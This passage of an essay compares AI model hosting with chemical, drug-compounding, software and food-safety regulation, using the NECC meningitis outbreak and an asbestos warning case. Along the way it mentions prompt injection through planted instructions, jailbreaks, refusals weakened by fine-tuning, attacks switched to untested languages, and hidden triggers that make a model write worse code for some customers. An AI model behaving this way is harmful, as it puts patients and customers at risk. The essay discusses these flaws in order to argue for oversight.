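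Two of the seven judges agreed with the outcome but thought the rule was too generous. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote that a supplier should have to either warn its customer of the danger or know that the customer is actually aware of it, since a warning costs almost nothing. Otherwise, each company in a chain could assume that the next one already knows, and none would give a warning. Partnership on AI raised much the same concern about the AI supply chain.

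If a court applied this reasoning to a host that sells a hospital access to a DeepSeek model, a general notice that AI can make mistakes would probably not be enough. The hospital already knows that, just as Johns-Manville knew asbestos was dangerous. But the hospital may not know that the model tends to obey instructions planted in documents, or that the host's filters barely reduce requests for malicious code. The host would be in a much stronger position if it had told the hospital about these weaknesses in writing and asked how the hospital would protect its staff and patients.

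The court also noted that a company may keep quiet about a hazardous ingredient if a warning would make its product less attractive. AI companies may have a similar incentive to leave out the name of a base model, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2.

However, the doctrine has a narrower purpose than AI safety because it deals only with warnings. A warning helps if people can act on it, as Webb could have by wearing a respirator. But a patient who reads that a chatbot is sometimes wrong still can't tell which answers are wrong, and a warning doesn't stop someone who is trying to misuse the model.

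### The New England Compounding Center

A compounding pharmacy mixes or alters a drug to suit a patient, for instance by leaving out a dye the patient is allergic to. The New England Compounding Center (NECC), in Framingham, Massachusetts, was licensed to do this but operated more like a manufacturer. In 2012 it made more than 17,000 vials of methylprednisolone acetate, a steroid that doctors inject to relieve back and joint pain. The vials contained no preservative, and fungus had contaminated three lots.

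A doctor in Tennessee reported an unusual case of fungal meningitis in September 2012, and NECC recalled the three lots about a week later. The oldest dated from May, and by then doctors had injected nearly 14,000 people. *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections* (2015), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a final count of 753 people infected in 20 states, of whom 64 died. Michigan had the most cases, with 264. Of the people infected, 325 did not have meningitis but only infections in or around the spine. The last reported patient fell ill 26 months after the injection, according to the CDC.

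NECC grew so large partly because of how American law divided oversight. States license pharmacies, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs and inspects the factories that make them. NECC held a pharmacy licence, so it didn't face the routine inspections and manufacturing standards that apply to a drug company. But it shipped drugs in bulk to clinics in 23 states, which the Massachusetts pharmacy board was poorly placed to supervise.

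The FDA had inspected NECC several times and sent it a warning letter in 2006. The agency later said that its powers were unclear, because the Supreme Court had struck down part of a 1997 law on compounding and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest still applied. Some members of Congress replied that the FDA had enough authority and had failed to use it. Both explanations have some merit, because uncertainty about who is in charge makes it easier for a regulator to put off using the powers it has.

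Congress responded in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act, which separates two kinds of compounder. Traditional pharmacies stay mainly under state supervision but need a prescription for each patient. A company that wants to supply hospitals and clinics without individual prescriptions can register with the FDA as an "outsourcing facility". It must then follow federal manufacturing standards, accept inspections on a schedule based on risk, report serious side effects, label its drugs as compounded and tell the FDA twice a year what it has made. In return, it doesn't need the FDA's approval for each drug.

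The reform left some gaps. Registration is voluntary, so inspectors still have to find companies that ought to register and haven't. The FDA also doesn't check whether a compounded drug is safe and effective before it goes on sale. But a hospital can now read its supplier's inspection results and look up whether the supplier has registered.

Congress based this distinction mainly on whom the compounder serves, and paid little attention to how much it changes the ingredients. NECC became dangerous because it prepared an ordinary drug badly and sent it to thousands of people it knew nothing about. By the same reasoning, a host that lightly retunes a model and sells it to a thousand firms needs closer inspection than a hospital that heavily retunes the same model for twenty of its own staff. Under a threshold based on training compute, the hospital would get the closer inspection.

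### Testing the comparison with AI

A formulator normally knows what is in its product, because it buys substances with standard names and adds them in measured amounts. A host can read every weight in a model and still not know what the model has learned. Developers rarely publish the training data, and no one can yet work out everything a model will do from its weights. Chemical supply chains are not fully transparent either, as the crocidolite in Johns-Manville's pipe shows, but a laboratory could have found the crocidolite by analysing a piece of the pipe.

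The comparison is weakest on predicting harm. A formulator can calculate a mixture's toxicity because a toxic ingredient becomes less toxic in proportion to its dilution. Fine-tuning follows no such rule. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on conversation summaries weakened Llama 2's refusals far more than fine-tuning on school mathematics did. The researchers couldn't predict this from the original model and the training data, so they had to run the fine-tuned model to find out.

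Even the correction for unknown ingredients fails with AI, because it assumes that the untested part of a product resembles the tested part. Suppose a host tests a model only in English, and half its customers write in Portuguese. The model might fail about as often in Portuguese as in English, but if it fails more often, attackers who discover this will switch to Portuguese. The share of untested traffic would then be a poor predictor of the share of successful attacks.

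Standard tests are also scarcer for AI models than for chemicals. Two competent laboratories that test the toxicity of the same substance by the same method should get similar results, and those results apply to every drum with the same composition. AI testers don't yet agree on which questions to ask, which may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro refused direct harmful requests much more reliably in FAR.AI's test than in Ubicloud's. Some faults, such as writing worse code for a particular customer, appear only if the tester happens to use the words that trigger them.

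Passing on information is the part of chemical regulation that AI companies could copy most easily. A safety data sheet for a model could list the base model, the hash of the exact file, the tests run and the model's failure rate on each, the filters that were on, and the languages and uses nobody has tested. Each company that changed the model would have to update the sheet before passing the model on. Developers' model cards already contain some of this, but a company that retrains the model can drop the card or copy it unchanged.

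REACH's treatment of unsupported uses would be especially valuable for hospitals. Microsoft advises against using its retrained R1 for medical advice. A formulator that ignored a similar warning from a chemical supplier would normally have to write its own safety report. A hospital that ignores Microsoft's advice doesn't automatically have to write anything, although the AI Act will eventually require evidence of safety for some medical uses. REACH's requirement to report problems back up the supply chain would also help, because a hospital that finds a new fault in a DeepSeek model currently has no general duty to tell DeepSeek or the host. But many chemical data sheets contain mistakes, so someone would have to check the sheets.

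Contaminated drugs are easier to recall than open-weight models. Investigators could trace the infections to three numbered lots, and clinics could take the remaining vials off the shelf, though nobody could recall the steroid from patients who had already received it. A developer can number each version of a model and ask hosts to withdraw it, but people who have downloaded the weights can ignore the request and make more copies, whereas a contaminated vial can be used only once.

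Inspectors could make useful checks on AI hosts even though models are hard to understand, just as an FDA inspector can notice mould in a clean room without understanding every reaction in a drug. They could check whether the file on the servers matches the one the host tested, whether the filters are on, whether the host retested after its last update, and what it did about complaints. These checks would have caught the altered model at Prime Intellect if an inspector had visited during the two days it was there, so the host would still need to run them continuously. Inspectors also couldn't visit everyone who runs a model at home.

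The biggest difference from chemicals is that some AI users try to defeat the safeguards. A model's refusals can fail overnight if one person publishes a jailbreak, whereas a solvent with a toxicity estimate of 500 mg/kg stays just as toxic however many people try to get around its label. People do misuse chemicals on purpose, but REACH and CLP mainly address accidents and ordinary exposure. The EU deals with bomb-making through a separate regulation on explosives precursors, which restricts what shops may sell to the public and requires them to report suspicious purchases. These rules are closer to a host's customer checks and account monitoring than to anything on a safety data sheet, and they work only while the seller controls the supply.

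### What an AI host can do that a formulator can't

A host's most important advantage over a drug compounder is that it can change a live service quickly. When NECC recalled its vials, staff at clinics in 23 states had to find them and stop using them. A host that discovers a dangerous fault in Kimi K3 can remove a tool, tighten a filter or go back to an older version for all its customers within minutes. If the change causes trouble, the host can reverse it just as quickly. It can't take back advice that people have already followed or data that an agent has already leaked, but acting quickly reduces the number of people harmed.

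A host can also test an AI model without using it up. It can send the model 10,000 prompts and then sell access to the same file. A laboratory has to open a vial to find out whether it is sterile, so it can test only a sample. If one vial in a hundred contained fungus, a test of 20 vials would have only an 18% chance of including a bad one. But a fault in a model file affects every customer at once, whereas a contaminated lot affects only the people who receive it.

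A host can also reach its users directly. It at least knows its business customers, and it can show a warning on the screen or contact the accounts that used a faulty version. Special Electric, by contrast, had no obvious way to find a truck driver in California who handled pipe made from somebody else's scrap. Cantil-Sakauye suggested in 2016 that information technology might make it easier for raw-material suppliers to find and warn the people at risk. That argument is stronger for an AI host, so a court may be less willing to accept that the host had to leave the warning to someone else.

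### Whether software or food is a closer parallel

A fair objection to the chemical comparison is that an AI model is software. Companies already build products from free components that strangers wrote, under licences that disclaim all liability. Attackers look for flaws in those components, and maintainers publish fixes. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool embedded in a huge number of products. Many companies spent weeks working out where they had used it. Lists of software components are meant to prevent such long searches, and the "AI bill of materials" that two House committees recommended is based directly on those lists.

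Software is a better guide for a host's engineers than paint manufacturing, because it can teach them more about attackers, updates and access permissions. But comparing models to software makes them look easier to repair than they are. The maintainers of Log4j could find the faulty code, change it and publish a new version for everyone to install. An engineer who finds a jailbreak in DeepSeek V4 Pro can't identify the weights responsible, and retraining may weaken some other behaviour. The usual remedy is to add a filter or limit permissions, which leaves the model itself unchanged, much as telling people to wear gloves leaves a chemical unchanged.

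Software is also a poor model for responsibility, because for decades suppliers left most of the risk with their customers. European lawmakers are now moving toward rules more like those that formulators follow. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to check components from others, including open-source ones, and to report any flaws they find to whoever maintains the component. The EU's new product liability rules also treat software as a product.

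Food safety is a closer analogy than chemicals or software in one respect. A restaurant kitchen can't inspect every piece of raw chicken for salmonella, so it assumes that some is contaminated and cooks all of it to a temperature that kills the bacteria, whichever farm it came from. Similarly, removing an assistant's access to email prevents leaks by email, whether the cause is a jailbreak, a planted instruction or a hidden trigger. A hospital can check that permission as easily as a cook can check a thermometer. It has no similar step for a wrong dose in an answer, so someone who knows the drug still has to read the answer.
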